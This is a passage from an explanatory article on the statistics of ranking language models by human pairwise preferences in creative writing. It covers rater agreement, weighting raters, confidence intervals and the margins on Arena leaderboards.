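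The scores can put the models in the right order even when the gaps between scores are wrong. The order is right if, whenever one model beats another, it also does at least as well as the other against every third model. This condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*, is weaker than requiring the gaps to add up. The running example meets it, but the experimental stories don't, because A beats B but does much worse than B against C.

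Xu and colleagues replaced win rates against a fixed opponent with comparisons between all pairs of models, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, even though the judge's preferences on single prompts were sometimes cyclic. A single score still worked well because the evaluation averaged over many prompts and opponents.

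An evaluator can keep the single score and publish enough detail to show where it fails. Listing the observed win rate for each pair beside the fitted one would show both the cycle and the problem with the experimental stories. With separate ratings for poems and letters, a reader who needs letters could see that B is the right choice, whichever model leads overall.

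## How much do raters disagree, and can a rating allow for it?

Two careful readers often choose different stories from the same pair. In studies of creative writing, trained readers usually agree moderately, while untrained readers often agree only slightly more than they would by chance. A rating system can allow for these differences by giving each rater a weight or estimating separate preferences for groups of raters. Both methods need a record of who cast each vote, and a weight meant to correct for carelessness can also reduce the influence of raters with unusual tastes.

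### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same output. It overstates how much they have in common, because two people who never read the stories would still agree about half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two raters read the same 100 pairs of stories by models A and B, and then 100 pairs by A and a much weaker model, D.

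| | Both choose A | They disagree | Neither chooses A | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45 | 30 | 25 | 70% | 52% | 0.38 |
| A against D | 65 | 30 | 5 | 70% | 68% | 0.06 |

If the disagreements split evenly, each rater chooses A over B 60% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Each rater chooses A over D 80% of the time, which raises chance agreement to 0.68 and leaves kappa close to zero. The raters may have read both sets equally carefully, but the formula counts the agreement expected from their shared preference for A as chance. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had this problem when two coders recorded which criteria people mentioned in explaining their judgments of literary style. For criteria that few people mentioned, raw agreement was 71% to 74%, but kappa was only 0.27 to 0.34.

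In pairwise evaluations, kappa also depends on how the evaluator labels the votes. If the stories appear in random order and the evaluator records "left" and "right" instead of "A" and "D", each option gets about half the votes, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40 in both rows of the table. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies also publish raw agreement.

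In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed on 71.4% of votes, but kappa was only 0.428, ranging from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. Researchers conventionally call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate". *Rubric Curriculum RL* also describes its annotators' agreement on stories as moderate, although their raw agreement was at least 77%.

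The studies below also use Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, and the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from the texts and how much from the raters.

### Trained readers agree more

In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), ten creative writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories, 12 by professional authors and 36 by language models. Three of the ten judged each story. Their agreement on individual tests averaged a kappa of 0.41, but their totals of tests passed had a correlation of 0.69. Adding up 14 answers cancels some of the noise in each one.

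The correlation of 0.69 probably overstates how well experts would agree when ranking models for a leaderboard. Professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the three models, all from 2023 or earlier, averaged between 9% and 30%. Two experts who agreed only on which stories were of professional standard would still have well-correlated totals. A leaderboard has to separate models from one another, which is harder.

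Trained raters also agree more than untrained raters about humour. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists an alpha of 0.40 for seven joke writers who rated how funny 80 texts were, and 0.12 for crowd workers who rated 10,000 texts. But training doesn't guarantee agreement. The same paper lists an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies of academics reviewing manuscripts.

The best direct comparison of trained and untrained readers is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The study recruited 28 people from leading American MFA programmes (postgraduate degrees for writers) and 516 college-educated general readers. Each pair contained an excerpt by an MFA writer and one by a language model, both imitating the same well-known author. Readers had to choose one without knowing which was which. Some models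 had only a prompt with sample passages, while others had been trained further (fine-tuned) on the author's complete works.

On writing quality, the two groups of readers voted as follows:

| | Kappa, MFA readers | Kappa, general readers | MFA readers who chose the model | General readers who chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 0.41 | 0.08 | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models | 0.67 | 0.12 | 58% | 70% |

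The percentages for prompted models follow from the published odds ratios. In a forced choice, an odds ratio that compares the two texts is the square of the ordinary odds, so the published ratio of 0.13 means that MFA readers chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, or nearly three to one. The paper exaggerates this preference by describing it as six- to eight-fold.

A kappa of 0.08 implies that two general readers chose the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. As a group, they still clearly preferred the models, because averaging many votes cancels much of the noise. If one rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). For the prompted models, 19 general readers and three MFA readers judged each pair of excerpts. Using kappa as a rough value for r gives a reliability of 0.62 for the general readers and 0.68 for the MFA readers, so the two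 panels' verdicts on a pair would be about equally repeatable.

Adding more general readers would measure general readers' opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't bring that opinion closer to the MFA readers' opinion. The prompted models would win about 53% of the time if an evaluator pooled all 22 votes on each pair, but about 42% if each group counted equally. The mix of raters can therefore decide the winner, just as the mix of prompts can.

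The MFA readers' higher agreement doesn't prove they were right, either. They came from similar programmes, which may have taught them to value the same things. They had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own.

### When experts and non-experts reverse the order

The disagreement was even greater in a study of very short stories. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 language models to write a story of about five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience served as experts and scored all 431 usable stories. Another 96 people without special training scored 273 of the stories, each of which received five ratings from this group.

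| Average creativity score, out of 5 | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |

The experts were also more consistent with each other. Their ICCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across the questions, against 0.43 to 0.71 for the non-experts.

Ismayilzada and colleagues looked for story features that predicted the scores. Experts gave higher scores to stories that differed from the others written around the same three words. Non-experts scored such stories lower and preferred stories with a larger vocabulary, which the models' longer stories tended to have. Non-experts could usually recognise a model's story, identifying the author correctly 81% of the time, so they didn't prefer the models' stories simply because they failed to spot them. Experts were right 94% of the time, and some of their low scores may reflect a dislike of machine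 writing.

Expertise may not be the main reason for the reversal, because the experts also read far more stories. Each expert read all 431, while the average non-expert read about 14. The models repeated themselves so much that "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories. Someone who has read hundreds of stories will notice this, but a non-expert who has read 14, or an expert who reads only a few pairs in a pairwise evaluation, could easily miss it. The study also had only two experts, neither a professional writer, so their shared opinion is weak evidence of what experts in general would prefer.

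### Carelessness, expertise and taste

A careless rater would vote differently after reading more attentively. An untrained rater might vote differently after learning to notice something, such as a stock phrase or an unearned ending. When two attentive, well-trained readers notice the same things and still choose different stories, their tastes differ. An evaluator should try to remove carelessness, but whether to remove inexperience depends on whose opinion the leaderboard should represent. A publisher of popular fiction may care more about general readers than about MFA graduates.

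Carelessness is a risk with crowd workers. *Art or Artifice?* cites research which found that 33% to 46% of them used language models to complete a task. If a worker pastes two stories into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the model's opinion is recorded as a human rating.

In the 2025 study of MFA and general readers, carelessness can't fully explain the low agreement among general readers. They had to justify each choice in two or three sentences. When they judged which excerpt better matched an author's style, they chose the fine-tuned models' excerpts about 80% of the time. Random clicking would pick the models half the time, so at most 40% of those votes could have been random, even if every attentive reader chose the model.

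Expertise seems to explain part of the gap between the two groups of readers. Among excerpts by prompted models, MFA readers tended to reject those that detection software rated as more likely to be machine-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that tendency. General readers' preferences were much less closely related to the software's scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues can't tell whether general readers missed the clichés or noticed them and didn't mind, which would be a difference in taste that training needn't correct.

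### Why the best marketing model won only 61% of the time

A small gap between ratings can mean that the models are similar or that the raters disagree. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) collected 11,012 comparisons of marketing ideas that sixteen models wrote for 100 brands. The raters were 678 advertising and marketing professionals, who saw no rubric and chose the response they preferred. They could also say that the two responses were too similar, or skip the pair.

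The Bradley–Terry scores (θ) range only from −0.27 to 0.18. With a difference of 0.45, or about 78 Elo points, the top model should beat the bottom one 61% of the time. Each model had nearly 1,400 comparisons, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is small for a list that runs from last-placed GPT-3.5 Turbo to leading models of 2025.

The same 61% could come from professionals who all lean slightly towards the top model, or from two equal groups, one choosing it 80% of the time and the other 42%. Carelessness would have to be very common to hide a large difference. If a fifth of the votes were random clicks, the top model would have won only 64% of the rest. If half were random, it would have won 72% of the rest.

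The breakdowns by country are evidence that Australian, British and American professionals do not have strong preferences that cancel out in the total. If they did, the ratings within each country would be much further apart, but most of the θs still lie between about −0.10 and 0.15. The order varies by country, with Americans favouring OpenAI's o3 and the other two groups tending to prefer DeepSeek Chat. Splitting the votes by age or gender did not significantly change the order, and the gaps stayed small within each type of task. Groups of raters with strong opposing preferences could exist only if they cut across all these divisions.

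The tasks probably kept the ratings close. Models had to write either an insight of fewer than ten words or a campaign idea of fewer than 50, which left little room for one to outwrite another. These professionals most likely found the models' short ideas similarly good, with personal taste adding an unknown amount of disagreement. Repeat votes on some pairs could measure that amount. The narrow range is weak evidence of how models would compare on stories of several hundred words, in which a model has far more chances to go wrong.

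### Giving each rater a weight

The standard Bradley–Terry model uses one curve for everybody. Several extensions estimate how reliable each rater is along with how good each model is.

Crowd-BT, from 2013, gives rater k a reliability η_k. If p is the win probability that the standard model predicts for A against B, then:

P(rater k chooses A) = η_k × p + (1 − η_k) × (1 − p)

A rater with η_k = 1 follows the model exactly, one with η_k = 0.5 votes at random, and one with η_k = 0 always does the opposite of the model. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes Crowd-BT as a model of flipped votes, while *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mixture of a skilled rater and a random one. The two descriptions are equivalent when η_k is above 0.5. For example, flipping 20%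 of a rater's votes has the same effect, on average, as replacing 40% of them with random votes.

The am-ELO method, which Liu and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of Elo and maximum likelihood, puts a weight a_k inside the curve instead:

P(rater k chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_k × (θ_A − θ_B)))

With a weight of 1, the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry. A higher weight means the rater responds more sharply to a difference in quality, and a weight of 0 means the rater is guessing. Xu and colleagues' judge-aware ranking uses the same formula for judge models but allows only positive weights.

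Crowd-BT suits careless raters better, while am-ELO suits raters who notice only large differences. Suppose a typical rater would choose story A over a terrible story 98% of the time. A Crowd-BT rater with η_k = 0.8 chooses A 79% of the time, because someone who clicks at random makes mistakes even on obvious pairs. A rater with an am-ELO weight of 0.5 chooses A about 88% of the time. On a close pair, where a typical rater chooses A 60% of the time, these two raters choose it almost equally often, at 56% and 55%.

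The program estimates the ratings and the raters' weights together, with no prior information about which raters are good. A rater whose votes agree with the overall ranking gets a larger weight, and so has more influence on that ranking. The evaluator also has to fix the scale of the weights, since noise sets the unit of the ratings. If weights can be negative, reversing the sign of every weight and the order of the whole ranking changes no prediction. When Liu and colleagues ran am-ELO five times without fixing the scale, two runs apparently produced one order and three produced its reverse. They solved this by making the weights add up to 1, which assumes that most raters vote responsibly.

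Weighting raters made a modest difference on real votes. Liu and colleagues started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations but kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes. On a measure of prediction where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, am-ELO scored 0.758 and ordinary Elo 0.749. am-ELO helped more when they deliberately corrupted some raters' votes. In most of these tests, it reduced the resulting inconsistency in the ranking to 30% of its level under Elo.

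Ignoring unequal reliability can also make error bars misleading. Xu and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and fitted both the standard and the weighted model to their votes. The standard model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often as votes accumulated, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. The weighted model's intervals still contained the true scores close to 95% of the time. The test favoured the weighted model, because the simulated votes were generated from it.

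### Do the weights silence minority taste?

A program that measures reliability by agreement with the ranking cannot distinguish an unusual reader from a bad one. Suppose 70 raters like plain prose and choose story A over story B 80% of the time, while 30 like ornate prose and choose B 80% of the time. If all raters count equally, A wins 62% of comparisons and leads by 85 points. If the evaluator excludes the 30 as unreliable, A wins 80% and leads by 241 points, even though the stories are the same.

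Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding raters whose weights are negative or very low. If a rater with a negative weight stays in the data, the program counts each of that rater's votes for B as evidence against B, which lowers B's rating.

To simulate vandals, Liu and colleagues reversed all of some raters' wins and losses, and am-ELO gave nearly all the altered raters negative weights. But a person whose taste was exactly opposite to the majority's would cast the same votes. The test is therefore good evidence that am-ELO finds people who disagree with the ranking, but it can't show that those people were careless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their weight mainly captures discernment and consistency with other annotators.

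Defenders of reliability weights can reply that the weights often reflect real inconsistency. Qian and colleagues, who use a similar weight for judge models, found a strong tendency for judges with higher weights to make fewer circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Whether a judge's choices are circular doesn't depend on other judges' choices, so this is independent evidence that the judges with lower weights were noisier. But judge models comparing summaries and similar texts may differ mainly in competence, whereas readers of fiction also differ in taste.

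A fairer method would weight human raters by how consistent their own choices are. The evaluator could show some pairs twice, with the stories in the opposite order, and give less weight to raters who often change their choice. The 30 fans of ornate prose would keep most of their influence, while people who clicked at random would lose theirs. This check wouldn't catch someone who always picks the longer story without reading either.

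Another answer is to model disagreement explicitly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give each judge a separate set of scores with two parts:

judge k's score for item i = γ_k × μ_i + u_k × v_i

Here μ_i is the item's consensus score and γ_k is the judge's sensitivity to the consensus. The second part describes disagreement the consensus can't explain. For example, v_i could measure how ornate a model's prose is and u_k how much a judge likes ornate prose. The full method allows several such dimensions.

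In their example, a programming expert and two general judges rank three answers. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The expert ranks them A-B-C, and the other two rank them B-A-C. If all three vote equally often, A beats B only 31% of the time, and collecting more votes makes B's lead more certain. A single weight can't describe the expert, who disagrees with the other judges about A and B but agrees that C is worst. The two-part method gives both the consensus for B and the expert's preference for A.

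The expert still loses in the consensus ranking, so the method shows minority opinion without giving it more influence. That is better than hiding it, and the method also improved prediction. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, Yu and colleagues predicted 65% of unseen votes correctly, against 58% for both ordinary Bradley–Terry and a model with only reliability weights. On their fourth dataset, the gain was just one percentage point. In one test on that dataset, a single biased source cast about as many votes as all the other judges together. The method failed to protect the ranking, and the result had a correlation of −0.33 with the original.

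Estimating personal preferences also takes many comparisons from each judge. In the main version of the method, these comparisons have to link all the models. Linking 16 models takes at least 15 comparisons, and a precise estimate takes far more. But the average professional in the Creativity Benchmark made only about 16.

### Estimating preferences for groups

When individuals vote too rarely for an evaluator to estimate each person's preferences, the evaluator can estimate the preferences of groups instead. Prolific's *HUMAINE* study does this for 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, asked more than 20,000 people to talk with pairs of unnamed models about topics they chose, and collected 21,352 judgments on 27 models.

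Each model has a baseline skill θ, plus an adjustment u for the rater's age group, one for ethnicity and one for political affiliation. The model's total adjustment for that rater is:

Δu = u_age + u_ethnicity + u_politics

The advantage of model A over model B is then:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (Δu_A − Δu_B) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on about the same scale as a single one. Wins for A, ties and wins for B occur in the proportions

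e^η : ν : e^(−η)

This is Davidson's tie model in different units. A gap of 1 here equals a gap of 2 in the θs used so far.

Suppose model B's baseline is 0.05 higher than A's. Among younger raters, A's age adjustment is +0.15 and B's is −0.05, and the other adjustments cancel. Then η = −0.05 + 0.20/√3 = 0.065, and A wins 53% of the decisive votes. If the age adjustments for older raters have the opposite signs, η is −0.165 and A wins 42%. To rank the models for a whole country, Prolific averages the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population in the census.

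Small groups would give erratic results if the program estimated each one separately. *HUMAINE* therefore uses *partial pooling*, which shrinks adjustments towards zero unless the votes contain a strong pattern. A parameter τ, estimated separately for age, ethnicity and politics, controls how large the adjustments can be. The vote counts in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which analyses a larger set of *HUMAINE* votes, show why this is needed. For the 15 models selected, one ethnic group had 14,266 votes and another only 1,392. The smaller count is about 13 votes per pair of models, so an observed win rate could easily be wrong by 25 percentage points.

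Age divided the raters most. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, coming first in the older groups in both countries. It was also first overall in 97% of the statistical simulations, and Prolific says the demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

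The age gap may partly reflect differences in topic rather than taste, because participants chose their own topics and younger and older people may have chosen different ones. A model that is good at the subjects older people raise could rank higher with them even if everyone judged answers the same way. A writing evaluation can remove this ambiguity by showing every group the same stories.

Demographic groups may also be the wrong way to divide readers of fiction. Two readers of the same age may have less in common than two fans of crime novels a generation apart. If the evaluator doesn't know the relevant groups, a *mixture model* can try to find them. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the model assumes several hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry ratings, and averages their win probabilities, weighted by group size. They call such models "notoriously difficult to analyze".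 An easier approach is to ask raters, before they vote, what they usually read, and use their answers in place of age or politics in the *HUMAINE* formula. Fans of ornate prose would then get their own ranking, and the program wouldn't have to guess whether their votes reflected taste or inattention.

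## How certain is a ranking?

A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons, but another 100 votes would probably give a different win rate. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this random variation. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of votes. For A it is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 50.4% to 69.6%. If an evaluator repeated the study many times with new, independent votes, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate. In Elo points, this interval is a lead of 3 to 144 for A.

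C's results narrow this range a little. A did better against C than B did, which is further evidence that A is stronger. The Bradley–Terry fit to all 300 votes puts A 72 points ahead of B, with an interval of 15 to 130.

### Three ways to get an error bar

The interval of 15 to 130 is calculated from how sharply the likelihood falls as the ratings move away from their best-fitting values. Each vote adds p(1 − p) to the information about a gap, where p is the fitted win probability. An even match adds the most (0.25), while a match that one side wins 90% of the time adds 0.09. The 100 votes between A and B add 23.9. The route through C adds 11.2, less than either of its links would alone, because their errors accumulate. The total is 35.2, so the standard error is 1/√35.2 = 0.169 in θ, or 29 Elo points.

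TrueSkill gives each model's score an error bar, σ. With no ties, τ set to 0 and the other settings at their standard values, A's σ would be about 0.55 after its 200 votes, and B's would be similar. If the two errors are independent, the error in the gap is √(0.55² + 0.55²) = 0.78, so A's lead of about 1.5 TrueSkill points has a margin of error of 1.5, and the interval only just reaches zero. This interval is wider than the Bradley–Terry one because TrueSkill doesn't track how the two estimates depend on each other. A model's σ also depends mostly on how many votes it has received and how close its matches were expected to be, and much less on whether the votes agree.

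The third method, the *bootstrap*, needs no formula. The evaluator draws 300 votes at random from the original 300, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then refits the ratings, repeats this at least 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of A's leads. For independent votes, the result is close to the formula's. The bootstrap is slower, though, and it fails for a model that rarely wins. If a model has won only one of its 12 comparisons, 35% of resamples will contain no win for it, and its rating in those resamples will be minus infinity unless the fit includes a prior.

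All three methods normally treat every vote as independent evidence, although votes in a writing evaluation are rarely independent. Fang and colleagues describe independence as a common assumption in statistical work on comparison data. It means that once the pairs are fixed, the result of one comparison is unrelated to the result of any other.

### The same raters, again and again

TrueSkill's update doesn't use the rater's identity, so one person's twentieth vote shrinks σ as much as a new rater's first vote would in the same match. The Bradley–Terry formula and the simple bootstrap have the same flaw.

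Suppose five raters cast the 100 votes between A and B, 20 each. A rater who likes A's spare style will tend to choose A again and again for the same reason, so those 20 votes contain less information than 20 votes from 20 people. If each rater casts m votes, and two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of A's win rate grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0, the votes are independent and the factor is 1. If ρ is 1, each rater always votes the same way, and the factor is m.

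With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, so the 100 votes are worth about 34 independent ones. The interval for A's win rate widens to 44% to 76%, and in Elo points A could be anywhere from 45 behind to 204 ahead, so A's lead is no longer clear. A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme. It means that raters' personal rates of choosing A have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so one rater might choose A 45% of the time and another 75%.

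More votes from the same five people would barely narrow the interval. Even if each person voted thousands of times, it would still run from about 46% to 74%, because five people are a small sample of readers. Fifty raters with two votes each would inflate the variance by a factor of only 1.1. An evaluator with a fixed budget for votes should therefore spread them over as many raters as possible.

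Prompts cause the same problem, because several votes on one pair of stories give little information about the models' other stories. Suppose the five raters all judge the same 20 pairs, which again makes 100 votes. If two votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.125, the prompts alone multiply the variance by 1.5.

### Resampling people and prompts

The bootstrap can account for clustering if the evaluator resamples whole clusters. To account for clustering by rater, the evaluator draws five times from the five raters, with replacement, and includes all the votes of each rater drawn. If a rater is drawn twice, each of their votes counts twice. To account for clustering by prompt, the evaluator resamples the 20 prompts in the same way. In an evaluation of three models, the evaluator should keep all the comparisons for a prompt together, because an unusually good story by A can win against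 both B and C.

When both raters and prompts matter, the evaluator can run three bootstraps and combine the variances:

variance = variance from raters + variance from prompts − variance from single votes

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms both include the noise in single votes. For the five raters and 20 prompts above, the results would be about as follows:

| What the evaluator resamples | Standard error of A's win rate | 95% interval |
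|---|---|---|
| Single votes | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% |
| Prompts | 6.0 points | 48% to 72% |
| Raters | 8.3 points | 44% to 76% |
| Raters and prompts combined | 9.0 points | 42% to 78% |

Another method draws both raters and prompts, and weights each vote by the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn. This is simpler to program but conservative. If the votes were independent, it would give about three times the correct variance.

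No resampling method works well with five raters, because five people are too few to show how much readers in general differ. Even the interval of 42% to 78% is probably too narrow. The calculation requires a prompt ID and a rater ID for every vote.

### How many votes does a small lead need?

An evaluator can estimate the necessary number of votes before collecting any. The usual target is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance that the study will detect a difference that really exists. If the better model's true win rate is p, the number of direct, independent votes needed is about:

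n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of reaching it. For small gaps, the formula simplifies to about 950,000 divided by the square of the gap in Elo points, so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed.

| True gap in points | Better model's win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60% | 200 |
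| 35 | 55% | 780 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 4 | 50.6% | 59,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |

If A's true win rate against B is 60%, the 100 votes in the running example had only about an even chance of showing that A was better. Clustering multiplies the number of votes needed by the same factor as the variance, so with a factor of 2.9, detecting a 20-point gap would take about 6,900 votes. Comparisons with other models provide some of the evidence indirectly, and choosing pairs carefully can further reduce the number of votes needed.

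A two-point lead may not be worth measuring, because the better model would win only about 503 of every 1,000 comparisons. Someone choosing a writing assistant would not notice the difference.

### How Arena calculates its margins

Chatbot Arena used the bootstrap for years. Its current software, Arena-Rank, uses a formula instead, and LMArena reports that this and other improvements made the calculation more than 30 times faster. In the example that comes with the software, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07 and a variance of 10.85. Multiplying the square root of the variance, 3.29, by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.46 and the published interval of 1117.61 to 1130.53.

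For each vote, the example loads only the two models' names and the winner, so its intervals can't account for one person having voted many times. If the data identified the raters, a formula could account for this by adding up each rater's deviations from the fitted predictions before calculating the variance.

Arena-Rank also reweights the votes, because voters compare some pairs of models far more often than others. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues described dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair. If voters compare A with B 900 times and A with C 100 times, each vote on A and C counts nine times as much as a vote on A and B, so the two pairs have equal influence.

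Reweighting brings the ratings closer to what a balanced schedule would give, which matters when the Bradley–Terry model fits badly. It also makes them noisier, because it gives a few votes a large influence. In this example, the 1,000 votes measure A's average win rate against B and C only as precisely as 360 evenly divided votes would.

Reweighting can correct for pairs of models that are rarely compared, but it can't supply results for pairs that are never compared, and it doesn't remove biases in the votes. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, therefore goes too far in saying that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site chooses.

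### The top of Arena's ranking

Claude Fable 5 led Arena's overall text ranking with 1507 ± 5 in the first week of September 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the leaderboard from a Chinese technology news site. Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 ± 4. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the two-point difference is √(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4, so Fable 5 could have been anywhere from about four points behind to eight points ahead. Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 1504 ± 11, based on only 2,906 votes.

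By 22 November, Google's newer models had overtaken all three. Arena's overall table for that date covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, with Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527 and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1520. It highlighted the seven-point lead but showed no margins of error. An undated version, apparently from slightly earlier, does show them. Its top two models, both from Google, scored 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and 1522 ± 5 from 20,779 votes. With margins that wide, a seven-point lead is well within the error. The first model would need roughly 18,000 votes before such a lead became clear.

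Claude Fable 5.2 was first in the creative writing category on the same day and only eighth overall. Arena's creative writing table had 1.5 million votes, about a sixth of the total, and its top five were:

| Model | Creative writing score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1525 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1521 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1518 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1518 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1504 |

This table has no margins either, but Arena's creative writing table of 3 March 2026 gives an idea of their size. The leader had 1487 ± 18 from 1,144 votes, and the second-place model had 1484 ± 9 from 5,602. If margins still shrink with votes at the same rate, the top two models in November would each need around 50,000 creative writing votes to make a four-point lead clear. No model in the March table had as many as 30,000. The November scores support at most a leading group of four, and even the 14-point drop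 to fifth place may not be clear if these new models have few votes.

Rankings in smaller categories are much less certain. In the December 2025 French ranking from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leader scored 1503 ± 47 from 179 votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, which is enough for a margin of about 20 points, but a category can contain only a fraction of a model's votes.

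Later scores allow a rough check of the margins. Three of the September models had few votes and margins of 9 to 11 points. By late November, their scores had moved by 2, 4 and 6 points, well within those margins. This is good evidence that Arena's margins cover how far scores move as similar users add votes, but it doesn't show how a different population of readers would vote.

Margins can also narrow without the score becoming a better measure of the same thing. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from conversations that began with a single model and that it turned into comparisons partway through. The extra votes narrowed the margins, but they also shifted the mix towards coding and longer, harder prompts. They introduced biases towards the model on the left and towards models from the company behind the earlier replies, and Arena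 added terms to the fit to correct for both. Since September 2025, the site has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which should reduce noise but might also exclude some people with unusual tastes.

### From score intervals to ranks

People often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. The difference is clear if they don't, but it may also be clear if they do, because both models are unlikely to be at unfavourable ends of their intervals at once. In the Arena-Rank example, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an interval of 1082 to 1114 and OpenAI's o3 has one of 1073 to 1086. These intervals overlap, but the difference is 18.5 points with a margin of error of 17.2 (if the errors are independent), so the Gemini model is ahead by the usual standard.

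Ranks need intervals too. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, from the best to the worst rank that the score intervals allow:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval is above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

In the creative writing table from March, the leader's rank spread was 1 to 8. The second model's was narrower, 1 to 6, because it had five times as many votes as the leader. In the French ranking, the leader's rank spread was 1 to 38, and each of the next nine models could also have been first.

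Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even when their score intervals don't. In the undated overall table, the first model's spread was 1 to 3 and the fourth's was 3 to 10, so they count as tied. But the first model's score interval started at 1516 and the fourth's ended at 1513, so even the strict test of separate intervals puts the first model ahead. The spreads also have no exact probability attached. With 427 models, about 21 true scores should fall outside their 95% intervals by chance.

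Dividing models into groups doesn't fully solve the problem. In the same table, the third model's interval overlapped both the first's and the fourth's, although the first and fourth were clearly different. Any boundary between groups therefore has to separate some models that can't be told apart from the votes. Ameli and colleagues form performance tiers with a clustering method that also uses how the chatbots' performances vary together. Such tiers are easier to read than hundreds of separate ranks, but models on either side of a boundary may still be equally good.

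A more practical measure is the *probability of being best*. To estimate it, the evaluator simulates many sets of ratings that fit the votes, or uses the bootstrap resamples, and counts how often each model comes first. In the running example, A has about a 99% probability of being best if all 300 votes are independent. If clustering makes the variances 2.9 times as large, the probability falls to about 93%.

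For the top three models in September, treating their errors as independent and ignoring all other models, the probabilities are:

| Model | Score | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1505 ± 4 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 ± 11 | 28% |

The third model was more likely than the second to be the best, because it had so few votes that its true score could easily have been much higher. Its true score could also have been much lower, so someone who wanted a safe choice might still have preferred the second.

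Uncertainty also tends to make the leader's score too high. Suppose four models are equally good and each score has a margin of 10 points. The highest of the four scores will be about five points too high on average, because that model got the luckiest votes. New models with few votes are especially likely to reach first place this way, and some of them are likely to drop back as votes accumulate.

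### Two votes that changed the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose deletion would change the top of a leaderboard. Testing every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings exactly. The refit confirmed every change they report, but a smaller set of votes might sometimes have been enough.

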